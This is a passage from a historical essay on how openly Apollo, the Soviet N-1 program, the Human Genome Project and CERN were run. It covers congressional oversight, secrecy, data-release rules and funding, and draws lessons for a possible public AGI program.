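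Even after this cut, NASA had 38 percent more than it had requested the year before, though Apollo's supporters could still count the cut as damage from the open debate. Webb was about to ask for more money, which gave him a good reason to sound worried. The cut may have delayed the work, but NASA met the deadline.

Congress did not know during the debate whether the United States had a rival in the race to the Moon. In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell returned from a tour of Soviet facilities and wrote to Dryden that, according to the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Soviet Union had rejected a crewed landing, at least for the time being. American newspapers began to ask whether NASA was racing against itself. In September Kennedy proposed a joint expedition, and a month later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country had no current plans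 to send cosmonauts to the Moon. This was roughly true, because the Soviet government had not yet approved a landing. The American bomb program had also continued after its German rival turned out not to exist, but in 1963 people could at least ask in public whether there was a rival.

### What the public thought

Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think Apollo was worth the cost. The only exception was a poll taken at the time of the landing in July 1969, when 53 percent thought it was. Between 45 and 60 percent said the government was spending too much on space. Launius, a historian, collected the polls because he so often heard people in the American space program say that the public had been enthusiastic about Apollo and that NASA later lost this support.

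Public support for space spending fell as the Moon landing approached. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16 percent wanted to increase it. Three and a half years later, 40 percent wanted cuts and 14 percent wanted an increase. In polls on whether the government should pay to send astronauts to the Moon, a majority said yes only once, in October 1965. Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on the wording of the question, but the results are consistent enough to rule out sustained public enthusiasm through the 1960s.

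Congress was much more enthusiastic than the voters. In May 1965, the House authorized another $5.18 billion for NASA by 389 votes to 11, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The First Major NASA Appropriation for the "Moonshot Program"*. Claude Pepper of Florida said he did not want the House to be to blame if anyone later found fault with the space program's progress. H. R. Gross of Iowa, one of the few opponents, wanted to pull back from "this moonshot business" until the government had its spending under control.

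Launius concludes that the United States went to the Moon for hard Cold War political reasons, and that the public mostly went along with it. An open program therefore does not need majority support for its spending, as long as elected leaders remain committed and voters tolerate it. The polls Launius cites offer only limited support to Chessen and Martell, who want an Apollo-style AGI program partly to win public trust. Launius did find that Americans thought well of NASA itself, but those surveys began in 1978, after the Moon landings had ended.

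### The fire and the Phillips report

On 27 January 1967, astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing in an Apollo capsule on the launch pad for a flight the following month. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at slightly above atmospheric pressure. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and used up the oxygen in about 25 seconds. The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. All three men died of asphyxiation. Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, and the first firemen took almost nine minutes to arrive.

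NASA investigated the accident itself. Its deputy administrator, Robert Seamans, recalled in a 1999 interview, published in The Space Review as *Capsule on fire*, that NASA's leaders knew people would object to the agency investigating its own mistakes, so they first got the agreement of President Johnson and the main committee chairmen in Congress. Six of the board's eight members worked for NASA, but the board still found badly designed wiring, poor workmanship and a wrench socket left in the capsule. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences accepted the investigation as thorough and objective in its report, *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). The committee blamed the accident on overconfidence after years of successful tests with pure oxygen, even though NASA had paid for research on the danger of fire.

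Congress had a harder time learning about an earlier warning because NASA did not tell it. In late 1965 Major General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, led a team that examined North American Aviation, which was building the capsule and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. NASA was having trouble with the company's schedule, costs and performance. Phillips sent his findings to the company on 19 December.

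Walter Mondale, a junior senator from Minnesota, asked NASA about a Phillips report at a hearing on 27 February 1967. He was acting on a reporter's tip, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The officials said they knew of no such report. Seamans recalled that George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, denied it existed and that Phillips agreed, but the committee's witness list for that day does not include Phillips. Seamans sensed that Mondale knew something, so he mentioned that NASA reviewed its contractors from time to time. In the car afterwards, Webb, who feared lawsuits worth millions of dollars, wound up the window between them and the driver and rebuked Seamans for volunteering information.

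The evasions continued for more than a month. In April the president of North American, Lee Atwood, told a House subcommittee that Phillips had not given the company a copy of any report. In May he told the senators that there had been a "very comprehensive and very complete" review and that he had given it great personal attention. Officials also argued that Phillips had written only notes. Mondale answered that the document was titled "NASA Review Team Report" and that the review team called it a report at least ten times. He forced NASA to admit that the report mattered, but the committee, which had repeatedly asked NASA for it, first obtained it through a leak.

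NASA's witnesses insisted that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that the burned capsule had been on the production line during Phillips's inspection, and that nobody had identified the exact source of the fire. They did not claim that the problems had caused the fire, but were more worried that, without it, Congress might never have learned how badly the work was going.

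NASA had hidden its serious doubts about a company building one of Apollo's rockets, and this kind of secrecy does not fit neatly into any of the four levels of openness. Apollo's purpose, budget and main milestones were public, and a senator could find out what a rocket cost and when it was supposed to fly. Congress also received plenty of technical content, but Mondale complained that NASA had a habit of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information."

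Brooke and Percy suggested that NASA promptly tell the committee about any major contract, such as one worth more than $20 million, that it expected to exceed its budget by 15 percent. NASA would also report any contractor on a major contract that missed major deadlines more than five times in a year, or whose problems called for a special review like Phillips's. They offered these numbers only as a starting point, but a rule of this kind leaves officials less room to decide that a problem is not worth mentioning.

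The full committee asked only that NASA keep it informed of significant problems. It accepted Webb's argument that not everything about the government's relations with contractors should be public, but rejected this as a reason to withhold information from the committee. The distinction between informing the public and informing an oversight committee would also matter in an AGI program, where some of the most important problems might be too sensitive to publish.

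The fire delayed the first crewed flight by about a year and a half. NASA developed a quick-opening hatch, removed most of the flammable material from the cabin and set up a flight safety office independent of the program's managers. Congress also required NASA to appoint a safety advisory panel. NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose by $472 million to $23.19 billion, mainly because the launches would be spread over a longer period. The official 1973 figure for Apollo was $25.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion, probably because it counts fewer of NASA's shared costs.

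In January 1968, the committee thought the landing might slip into the 1970s. It defended the deadline as a tool for managing the program, but Brooke and Percy warned NASA not to treat it as an order and said that a delay for safety would be no disaster. NASA met the deadline despite the months of public hearings, and two American astronauts walked on the Moon on 20 July 1969.

Less than three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his Soyuz 1 failed. According to Erickson's *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race*, the authorities lied to the public about the cause, and even the internal report left it out. Workers at the factory knew somebody had violated the procedure for testing the parachutes, but they kept quiet to protect themselves, and an innocent parachute designer took the blame. A second Soyuz, due to launch afterwards and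 meet the first in orbit, would probably have crashed for the same reason.

NASA officials, too, tried to hide an embarrassing document, and hundreds of well-trained Americans had failed to see that the test was dangerous. Openness did not prevent the accident, but it made the causes much harder to hide, because there was a reporter to receive the tip, a senator who could question officials in public, and somebody willing to leak the report.

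### The N-1 program

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N-1, began in 1960 without a clear mission. Its designers considered using it for military purposes, a large space station or flights to Mars. Sergei Korolev, who was in charge, had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, but his name never appeared in public during his lifetime. In July 1963 he made a Moon landing his first priority for the rocket, and a year later he persuaded Khrushchev to approve it.

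The Soviet government committed itself to a Moon landing in a top-secret decree on 3 August 1964. Russian officials declassified a draft of the decree in 2003, and the historian Asif Siddiqi found it in a Moscow archive. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) shows how optimistic the plan was. Cosmonauts would land in 1967 or 1968, three or four years after the decree, whereas Kennedy had given NASA more than eight. The budget for the landing project was 700 million rubles for 1965 to 1970, but the project cost about 1.58 billion in the second half of the decade and had cost 2.4 billion in total by the start of 1973.

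Siddiqi estimates that the decree's cost estimate was off by a factor of nearly two, but he compares the cost of the landing project with the budget for all the lunar projects, including robotic probes and a flight around the Moon. Measured against the landing project's own budget, the error was considerably larger. The numbers were a compromise among designers, ministers and industrial managers, and Siddiqi suspects that the designers kept their estimates low because the military and the party were not very interested in the Moon. Open programs can also have this problem, but in the United States people like Weaver publicly argued that the official estimates were too low.

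Rival design bureaus, each led by a powerful chief designer, fought over the program. Korolev wanted supercold fuels, which could lift more. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, preferred fuels that could stay in a missile for long periods, which the military needed. A commission decided against Glushko in 1962, and Korolev had to turn to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who was new to rocket engines, for engines. Glushko then joined another rival, Vladimir Chelomei, and in 1967 they won approval for their own Moon rocket, which the government soon canceled. Siddiqi's Smithsonian magazine article *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* compares this to a NASA contractor losing a competition and carrying on with its own version anyway.

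Kuznetsov's engines were much weaker than those of the Saturn V, so the first stage of the N-1 needed 30 of them. Getting so many engines to work together was a serious problem, and the designers had to plan for one or two failing. They could have studied this by firing the whole stage on the ground, but a suitable test stand would have taken money and time that Korolev did not have, so he decided to do without one. His deputy Leonid Voskresensky objected so strongly that Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick. Voskresensky resigned in 1964.

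The N-1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and each time it failed before the first stage had finished burning. On the second flight, on 3 July 1969, it fell back and destroyed its launch pad, less than three weeks before the American landing. Soviet officials said nothing in public. The American astronaut Frank Borman was visiting Moscow at the time, and when a journalist asked whether the Soviet Union would try to reach the Moon before Apollo 11, his hosts would neither confirm nor deny it.

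American intelligence already knew about the explosion. The CIA reported it in President Nixon's daily briefing on 5 July, and in August a CORONA spy satellite returned pictures of the ruined pad. Some of this later reached the press through intelligence sources, as in Time's *The Moon Disaster at Tyuratum*. As with the atomic bomb, secrecy hid more from a country's own citizens than from its main rival. Apollo was public, but the US government classified most of what it knew about the Soviet program, so the taxpayers funding the race could not see how it was going.

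The Soviet government ended the N-1 program in 1974 and continued to deny that it had tried to land anyone on the Moon. Marcus Lindroos, who edited an online history of the program, dates the first official admission to 18 August 1989. By then, much of the work had been lost. The Soviet space writer Igor Afanasyev, quoted in Readex's *Mishin Control*, says officials had several finished rockets taken apart and most of the design documents destroyed, and that lunar craft fell to pieces in closed museums and institutes. NASA's failures left a long public record, but Soviet engineers who wanted to learn from the N-1 had to rely largely on the memories and notebooks of people who had worked on it.

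### An American test as a signal

According to Siddiqi's article, an American launch played an important part in the Soviet decision. In May 1964, NASA used a Saturn I rocket to put a model of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit. Until then, Soviet managers could tell themselves that the American schedule was only tentative. The test alarmed them more than anything NASA had done before, and within three months Khrushchev had approved the landing program.

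The test was one of several reasons. In his 2004 article, Siddiqi dates the change in Soviet thinking to 1963, when news reports from the United States showed that NASA was serious. Korolev also had his own motive, since a race to the Moon would give the N-1 a purpose. Work on the rocket had almost stopped because the Defense Ministry saw little use for one so large and was withholding money. The test probably strengthened an argument he was already making.

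The Soviet Union did not join the race until three years after Kennedy's announcement, partly because its leaders did not believe the Americans could keep to the schedule. Visible progress was more convincing. If a rival government reacts to an open AGI program in the same way, it will pay more attention to what the first strong models can do than to the goals Congress sets.

A secret program can also provoke a rival. By 1968 the CIA had signs that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon, and this encouraged NASA to adopt a more ambitious schedule, according to Erickson. That August NASA added a flight around the Moon, Apollo 8, which it carried out in December. Two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft had made the trip that autumn, but both had serious failures on the way back, and Soviet managers canceled a crewed flight planned for early December. The Soviet threat was real but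 less advanced than it may have looked from the outside, and with better information the Americans might have felt less need to hurry.

Hiding the May 1964 test would have defeated the purpose of NASA's program, because Kennedy wanted the world to see the United States win. A government that wanted AGI for military advantage would gain less from such a display and have more reason to keep its results secret.

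### Why the Soviet Union lost

Vasily Mishin, who took over from Korolev in 1966 and led the N-1 program through its four failures, later credited much of Apollo's success to its openness. In a monograph that Readex quotes, he wrote that Apollo "was not cloaked in secrecy" and that this made it easier for organizations to exchange data. Information moved between managers and their staff, and from one contractor to another, which made it possible to follow the work's progress.

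This probably mattered, because a Moon rocket consists of parts from hundreds of suppliers, and a change in the weight of one part can cause trouble for the makers of several others. NASA tracked about 90,000 key events across 800 organizations. By contrast, according to Erickson, a Soviet engineer told the writer James Harford that he did not know what the next department in his own company was doing. Erickson also reports that Joseph Gavin, who directed the building of the American lunar lander, thought the Soviet system could not have worked with the openness and informal communication that Apollo relied on.

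In Smithsonian magazine, Siddiqi names the late start, the disorder among the design bureaus and the lack of money as the main causes, and does not include secrecy. He does not think the late start was necessarily the most important. The organizations that built space rockets also built missiles, and the military, which controlled much of the funding, wanted to catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons. Rodion Malinovsky, the defense minister, told fellow officers in 1965 that the country could not afford flights to the Moon and would not make them.

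Siddiqi's explanation is the more convincing of the two. Mishin had a personal interest in blaming the system, since he was in charge when all four rockets failed. The Soviet Union had also launched the first satellite and the first man into space under the same secrecy. NASA took many of its methods for coordinating contractors from American missile programs such as Polaris and Atlas, whose designs were not public. Engineers can share information well inside a secret program if the people running it allow them to, though openness to the public makes this easier.

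Secrecy probably worsened the disorder and the shortage of money. Harford thought that Congress and the press would never have tolerated a feud like the one between Korolev and Glushko. That may be too generous, given how long Congress knew nothing about the trouble at North American. But no Soviet legislator could ask in public why the government was paying for a second Moon rocket after choosing the first, or whether the budget for the landing was realistic. When Voskresensky concluded that it was reckless to fly the N-1 without testing its first stage, he could argue with Korolev or resign, but he could not take his concerns to a legislature or a newspaper that would make them public.

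## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded international effort to read the complete genetic instructions of a human being. It officially ran from 1990 to 2003. Like Apollo, it had a public purpose, budget and milestones. It also published its technical content, much of it within a day of producing it.

A genome is the full set of an organism's DNA. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing the human genome means finding the order of its about 3 billion bases. Machines can read only short fragments, so researchers cut many copies of the DNA into random pieces, read the pieces and have a computer join them where they overlap. Francis Collins led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Human Genome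 Project*, Collins (1998) compared the genome to a stack of books as high as the Washington Monument, with every page cut into scraps. The public project first worked out which part of the genome a batch of fragments came from, which made them much easier to put back together.

### From bomb survivors to a line in the budget

The project grew partly out of research on nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission had studied what radiation does to living things, and the Department of Energy inherited that work. In December 1984 the department held a meeting in Alta, Utah, on whether new methods could detect extra mutations among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The scientists concluded that the methods could not. A year later Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's health research, was reading a draft report on the subject when he had the idea of sequencing the whole genome. This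 account comes from *The Human Genome Project*, a history by Cook-Deegan, a physician who had worked for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

DeLisi moved quickly. When a colleague warned him that biologists would call the work drudgery, he replied that the only question was whether to spread it over 30 years or compress it into 10. By 18 December 1986 he had an agreement with the White House budget office for several years of funding, before his own scientific advisers had discussed what the project should cost. He took $4.5 million from other programs to start the project. The War Department had also diverted money to the atomic bomb, but DeLisi had to give Congress a written justification for his transfer.

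He had a powerful ally in Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, whose state depended on nuclear weapons laboratories. "What happens if peace breaks out?" Domenici asked at a meeting in May 1987, and a guest suggested that the laboratories might work on the genome.

Many biologists were hostile to the project. At a meeting in June 1986, the Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert estimated that sequencing the genome would cost $3 billion, or a dollar per base. The geneticist David Botstein warned that researchers would become "indentured" to mindless sequencing, and the audience applauded. Opponents feared losing their own grants, and many did not want the Department of Energy to run a biology project. James Wyngaarden, the director of NIH, compared the department's proposal to the National Bureau of Standards proposing to build the B-2 bomber.

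Scientists had also objected to Apollo in 1963 without changing its goal, but the genome project's critics had more influence. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set up a committee under Bruce Alberts, a biologist who had written against large targeted projects, and included known skeptics such as Botstein. In early 1988 the committee recommended mapping the chromosomes before sequencing them, studying simpler organisms as well, and paying for better machines, a plan the skeptics could support. It asked for $200 million a year for 15 years, a figure that involved a good deal of guesswork. Botstein had offered his colleagues a choice of $50 million, $100 million or $200 million. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, expected them to pick the middle option, so he added a fourth option of $500 million.

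The Office of Technology Assessment published its own report the same year. It left the science to the National Research Council and examined how NIH and the Department of Energy could share the work. Its staff sent drafts to about 200 people, and more than 100 people attended each of its four meetings. After two hearings on the programs, the Senate voted 88 to 1 for a bill to create a task force over both agencies. The agencies signed a memorandum of understanding in the fall of 1988 to stop the House from passing the bill too. Cook-Deegan thinks the memorandum's wording hardly mattered, but the agencies began to plan together and soon found that useful.

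Congress still had to approve the funding each year. For fiscal 1988, the House voted NIH $30 million for genome research and the Senate voted $6 million. The two chambers compromised on $18 million, and a general budget cut reduced this to $17.2 million. Two years later, a last-minute proposal would have moved $12 million of the genome budget to programs for the homeless. It failed, and NIH received $59.5 million for genome research.

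By Cook-Deegan's account, DeLisi's plan needed the direct approval of only a handful of people, while the NIH program needed scores of approvals and involved hundreds or thousands of people. Yet the NIH process did not take much longer, and both agencies had dedicated genome budgets in fiscal 1988. The wider debate also produced a better plan, since DeLisi's had neglected genetic mapping and other organisms. But the debate was mostly among scientists and officials, and three years into the work the public still knew very little about the project. Congress did not always treat critics politely, either. Mervis, in *On Capitol Hill*, describes a supposedly routine hearing at which a prominent senator attacked one of them.

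### Plans and results

NIH and the Department of Energy published three plans for the project.

| Plan | Main targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, for fiscal 1991–1995 | Chromosome maps and trial sequencing of simpler organisms; the human sequence by 2005 | Scientists met many goals early, and the agencies replaced the plan in 1993 |
| 1993, through fiscal 1998 | Updated goals for the same work | The project had met or exceeded all of them by June 1998, according to Collins |
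| 1998, through 2003 | The full human sequence by 2003 | Draft in June 2000; completion in April 2003 |

The project finished the draft a year ahead of schedule, according to the Department of Energy, and scientific papers describing it followed in February 2001. The project ended two years before its original completion date.

When the project announced in 2003 that the genome was complete, it was using a technical definition. Its scientists had agreed at a meeting in 1997 that a finished sequence could contain a few gaps and no more than one error in 10,000 bases. Some parts of the genome repeat the same letters so often that the machines of the time could not piece them together, and researchers did not close the last gaps until 2022. Anyone who knew the published standard could see that the 2003 announcement did not cover every base.

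Public targets also showed how much work remained. In June 1998, about halfway through the planned 15 years, the project had finished almost 150 million bases, or 5 percent of the genome. By the end of 1999 it had finished 15 percent. President Clinton's budget for fiscal 2001 set NIH the goal of finishing a third by the end of that year, according to Nextgov's *Crunching through the human genome* (2000). These figures make the project look further behind than it was, because the plan was to make the maps and improve the machines before sequencing on a large scale. Between 1990 and 1998 the cost of a finished base fell from $10 to about 50 cents, though in 1987 some scientists had promised a price of a few pennies.

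The 1990 plan called for about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion. Congress provided less than that annual amount at first and more later. The Department of Energy's *Budget* lists $135 million for fiscal 1991, $223 million for 1995 and $437 million for 2003. Spending from 1991 to 2003 totaled about $3.6 billion before adjusting for inflation, or roughly $3 billion in 1991 dollars based on consumer prices. The United States therefore spent about what the planners had expected, but over 13 years instead of 15.

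The early work cost less than expected. Collins told Congress that NIH had planned to spend more than $1 billion, in 1991 dollars, between 1991 and 1997 and had spent about 25 percent less. The totals include research on mice, worms, disease and new technology, so they are not the price of one human genome. They leave out what other countries paid and the large contribution of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity.

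### The Bermuda Principles

Biologists normally released their data when they published a paper. In 1992 NIH and the Department of Energy told the project's laboratories to release theirs within six months. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust invited about 50 scientists and officials to Bermuda, where John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis proposed a much stricter rule. Every large laboratory would automatically put its human sequence online, preferably every day, as soon as it had assembled a stretch of more than 1,000 bases. Finished sequence would go straight to public databases. In 1998 Collins told Congress that all federally funded sequencers had agreed to release new data within 24 hours.

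Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) explain in *The Bermuda Triangle* that Sulston and Waterston already worked this way on the genome of a tiny worm. Worm researchers had long shared unpublished data to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. But few people expected to make money from worms, whereas laboratories were racing to find and patent human disease genes.

Some objections were about quality. One participant said that colleagues disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everybody would see when something had gone wrong. The geneticist Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter, who ran a private nonprofit institute, and his colleague Mark Adams argued that the rule might suit the big centers but not everyone else.

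Other objections were commercial. American inventors could apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, but in Europe publication ruled out a patent at once. The German government had promised a group of companies three months of privileged access to its laboratories' data.

The competing laboratories accepted the rule partly because it protected them from one another. Each could see what the others had sequenced, and a big center could not withhold its data while it searched for valuable genes. Daily release also made it difficult to patent a stretch of DNA whose function nobody knew. Many biologists feared that such patents would block later research, as did the drug company Merck, which had already paid for Waterston's group to publish fragments of human genes. Some also thought that scientists who received so much public money owed the public the results.

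NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90 percent of the project's human sequencing and required rapid data release in their grants. In March 1997 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy, Aristides Patrinos, warned the German research ministry that a program with restricted data was, by definition, not part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, a leading German sequencer, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. The ministry suspended the companies' privileged access that month.

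The consensus in Bermuda was weaker than the unanimous endorsement the project's newsletter reported. There was a show of hands, but Olson doubted that even a majority agreed, and Collins wrote "I think we agreed" in his notes. Some centers also fell short of the rule, and in 1997 were still releasing data only once every three months.

Even so, the rule helped the project's leaders manage the work. From 1997 a center could reserve only about three times as much of the genome as it had released the year before, so a center that promised too much soon lost its claim. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this kind of pressure "punishment by public humiliation". The rule also benefited outsiders, such as a Harvard biologist who checked the new data every night for genes active in nerve cells. He was downloading information for further research,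 whereas someone who downloads the weights of an AI model gets a working product.

### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines, announced a new company that would "substantially complete" the human genome in three years. The Department of Energy's newsletter article *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998) put the cost at $300 million. The company, soon named Celera, expected to have more sequencing capacity than the rest of the world combined, according to Nextgov's *DNA decoding draws competition* (1998).

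Celera planned to save time by skipping the maps. It would cut up the whole genome at once and use computers to reassemble it, which in Collins's comparison meant mixing the scraps from all the books. It would release data every three months and patent 100 to 300 "gene systems".

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the public project on 17 June. The House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998) contains the opening statements. The chairman, Ken Calvert, noted that the government had spent about $1.9 billion and that Venter was offering to sequence the genome for a tenth of the federal program's cost. He asked whether Venter's company would make the program redundant. Tim Roemer, the senior Democrat, asked whether Congress should cut the program on the basis of a promise, and worried about private control of genetic information.

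Collins answered that nobody had tried Celera's method on such a large genome and that the result would probably have tens of thousands of gaps. He also doubted that the company would keep releasing its data under business pressure. Venter and Olson testified at the same hearing, and Olson criticized the private plan even though he disagreed with the Bermuda rule. Congress did not cut the program.

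In his testimony, Collins still gave 2005 as the date for the full sequence, "and sooner if at all possible". The plan the agencies published in October moved the date to 2003. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000 and published them the following February.

Competition probably accounts for most of this change. The project's leaders brought the date forward by two years within five months of Venter's announcement. The hearing record also includes a *New York Times* headline, from the same week in May as the announcement, reporting that the Wellcome Trust had doubled its commitment. The reaction did not depend on a sudden increase in American funding, since the federal genome budget grew by 4 percent in fiscal 1999, down from 14 percent the year before.

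The project might have finished early anyway. It had been ahead of its plans since 1993, and by the time of the first Bermuda meeting Sulston and Waterston believed they could beat the 2005 deadline with small improvements to existing methods. Competition had helped before, too. Cook-Deegan thinks NIH would have acted more slowly in the 1980s if the Department of Energy had not tried to take the lead.

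Openness helped speed up the project by letting laboratories in six countries divide up the genome without much duplication. It also gave the public side a reason to hurry, because its scientists feared that a private company would control the sequence. At the planning meeting after Venter's announcement, their advisers called for "all possible steps" to keep the data in the public domain. Openness also helped the competitor, Celera, which used the public project's data in its own draft. The public laboratories did not have daily access to Celera's data.

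In 1998 Patrinos and others at the Department of Energy considered a joint effort with Celera, but it came to nothing after the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out. A merger would have avoided some duplicated work, but it would also have put the Bermuda rule at risk and removed the pressure that led to the earlier date.

### The cost of Celera's restrictions

Celera's rights over its data gave economists an unusual chance to measure how much such rights hinder innovation. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that the public project sequenced first. Celera kept control of its genes for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and put them in the public domain. Until then, firms had to negotiate a license to use them commercially.

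Williams then looked at how much scientists had learned about each gene and whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Genes that had been public from the start kept their advantage even after the restrictions ended.

The two groups of genes might have differed in other ways. The public laboratories might have started with the most medically interesting genes, for example, which would have attracted more research anyway. Williams therefore also compared the same genes before and after they became public, and still found that the restrictions had reduced research.

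Her result is good evidence for releasing data early. It does not show that science would have been better off without Celera, because she compares Celera's genes with genes that were always public and does not estimate how much later the public project would have reached them on its own. Celera may have slowed research on the genes it controlled while speeding up the sequencing of the rest.

### The ethics program

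When Watson became head of the NIH genome office in October 1988, he said at his first press conference that the office should spend some of its money on the ethical implications of its work. Genetic tests could help doctors, but employers and insurers might use them to turn people away. Scientists had also supported eugenics earlier in the century, and Watson thought the project had to be candid about possible abuses.

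NIH set aside 3 percent of its genome budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. The Department of Energy had made no such commitment when its representative appeared before Senator Al Gore in November 1989. Gore told him the department should make one, and mentioned that there would be more hearings. NIH later raised its share to 5 percent. The Department of Energy says the two agencies set aside between 3 and 5 percent of their budgets, which would total roughly $110 million to $190 million over the life of the project.

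The usual criticism of the program is that it had little power over the project. It could pay for studies, hold meetings and suggest laws, but it could not delay the sequencing or attach conditions to it, and the agencies whose work it examined also funded it. Watson wanted to produce the maps and the sequence as fast as possible while working out laws against misuse, and he never meant the program to slow the project down.

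The laws came much more slowly than the data. In October 1991 a House committee discussed the danger of a "genetic underclass", according to Human Genome News' *Congress Hears Testimony on ELSI Issues* (1991). At the Celera hearing almost seven years later, Roemer said that nobody had ever fully addressed privacy. Much of the blame belongs to Congress, since a research program cannot pass laws. But the project set a date for finishing the sequence and none for the protections meant to accompany it. Congress did not prohibit health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information until 2008, five years after the project ended.

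## CERN and the Superconducting Super Collider

A particle accelerator drives protons or other particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide, so physicists can study what comes out. Higher energies generally need bigger rings, and by the 1980s the next ring would cost billions. The United States started building one, the Superconducting Super Collider, in Texas. Congress canceled it in October 1993, after the project had spent about $2 billion. Fourteen months later the member states of CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

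The way governments committed money and the tunnel CERN already had help explain why Europe finished the Large Hadron Collider while the United States did not finish the Superconducting Super Collider. Openness does not explain the difference, because both projects had a public purpose, budget and schedule.

### The 1953 Convention

In December 1949, at a conference in Lausanne, an official read out the French physicist Louis de Broglie's proposal for a multinational laboratory. Six months later, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution at UNESCO in favor of regional laboratories. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi and UNESCO's science director, Pierre Auger, then traveled around Europe persuading governments. The British asked what else the money could buy, and Niels Bohr in Copenhagen had his own plans, according to a blog post on CERN's origins by Konrad Seifert.

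Eleven countries signed a planning agreement in February 1952. Twelve, including West Germany and communist Yugoslavia, took part in the Paris conference that approved the CERN Convention on 1 July 1953, according to the conference record on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site. The Convention came into force on 29 September 1954, almost five years after de Broglie's proposal, whereas Congress had taken ten months to pass the Atomic Energy Act.

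The original *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (UK Foreign Office, 1960) limits CERN to "pure scientific and fundamental" nuclear research and closely related work, and forbids any concern with "work for military requirements". CERN must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. It must also publish annual reports and audited accounts. The treaty therefore covers purpose, budget and technical content, more than any American law required of Apollo or the Human Genome Project.

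CERN's member governments promised less openness about their own research. They agreed to help scientists and information move between countries, but no member has to share anything if it thinks doing so would harm its security.

A Council runs CERN. Each member state sends up to two delegates and has one vote, whatever it pays. In the first years, Greece paid 0.97 percent of the costs and had the same vote as France and Britain, which paid 23.84 percent each. The Council decides most matters by simple majority, but adopting the budget takes a two-thirds majority of the states voting, approving a new program takes two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member takes a unanimous vote.

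Every three years CERN's Council sets each country's share of contributions according to its average national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The original treaty capped any one state's share of the basic program at 25 percent. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, lets the Council choose the cap and set a minimum period for taking part in a program, with a limit on spending during that period. A state that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote unless two-thirds of the members excuse it.

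### What the founding governments wanted

Some of CERN's founders had political aims, though its admirers often describe it as science without politics. Amaldi wanted to stop Italian physicists from leaving for the United States. He also believed real science had to be free of the military. In 1946 he turned down a professorship in Chicago because the secrecy around Enrico Fermi's work there shocked him.

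By Seifert's account, Rabi, who had helped with the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, saw a shared laboratory as a way to stabilize Western Europe and bring West Germany back into it. A big laboratory without reactors might also slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe, and Americans could use the science it produced. Seifert, who wants Europe to build a similar laboratory for AI, calls his account a "patchwork of inferences", so it is weak evidence of Rabi's thinking.

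The historian John Krige makes a broader and better documented case in *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* (2006). He argues that American officials and scientists supported basic research in Europe partly to strengthen the Western alliance, and that Europeans accepted the help because it suited their own plans. The Convention fits this interpretation. Its list of CERN's activities includes two accelerators and research on cosmic rays and theoretical physics, but no reactor. The ban on military work did not disadvantage the United States, which had its own weapons laboratories, and France and Britain could still develop bombs in theirs.

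Governments can therefore have strategic reasons for wanting an open civilian laboratory, and the laboratory can still keep its rules. In a chapter of Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues' *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), the physicist John Ellis writes that, to his knowledge, CERN has always strictly applied its ban on military work. He recalls visiting a possible partner with a director-general, where the meeting fell into a chilly silence after the hosts mentioned that they worked on military lasers. CERN dropped another institute after learning that it worked on ballistic missiles.

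The ban has practical limits. CERN works with some institutes that also do military research, as long as a fence separates the two groups. About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries use the laboratory, and Ellis admits CERN can hardly check what each of them does with the knowledge. This matters little for the Higgs boson, which has no known military use.

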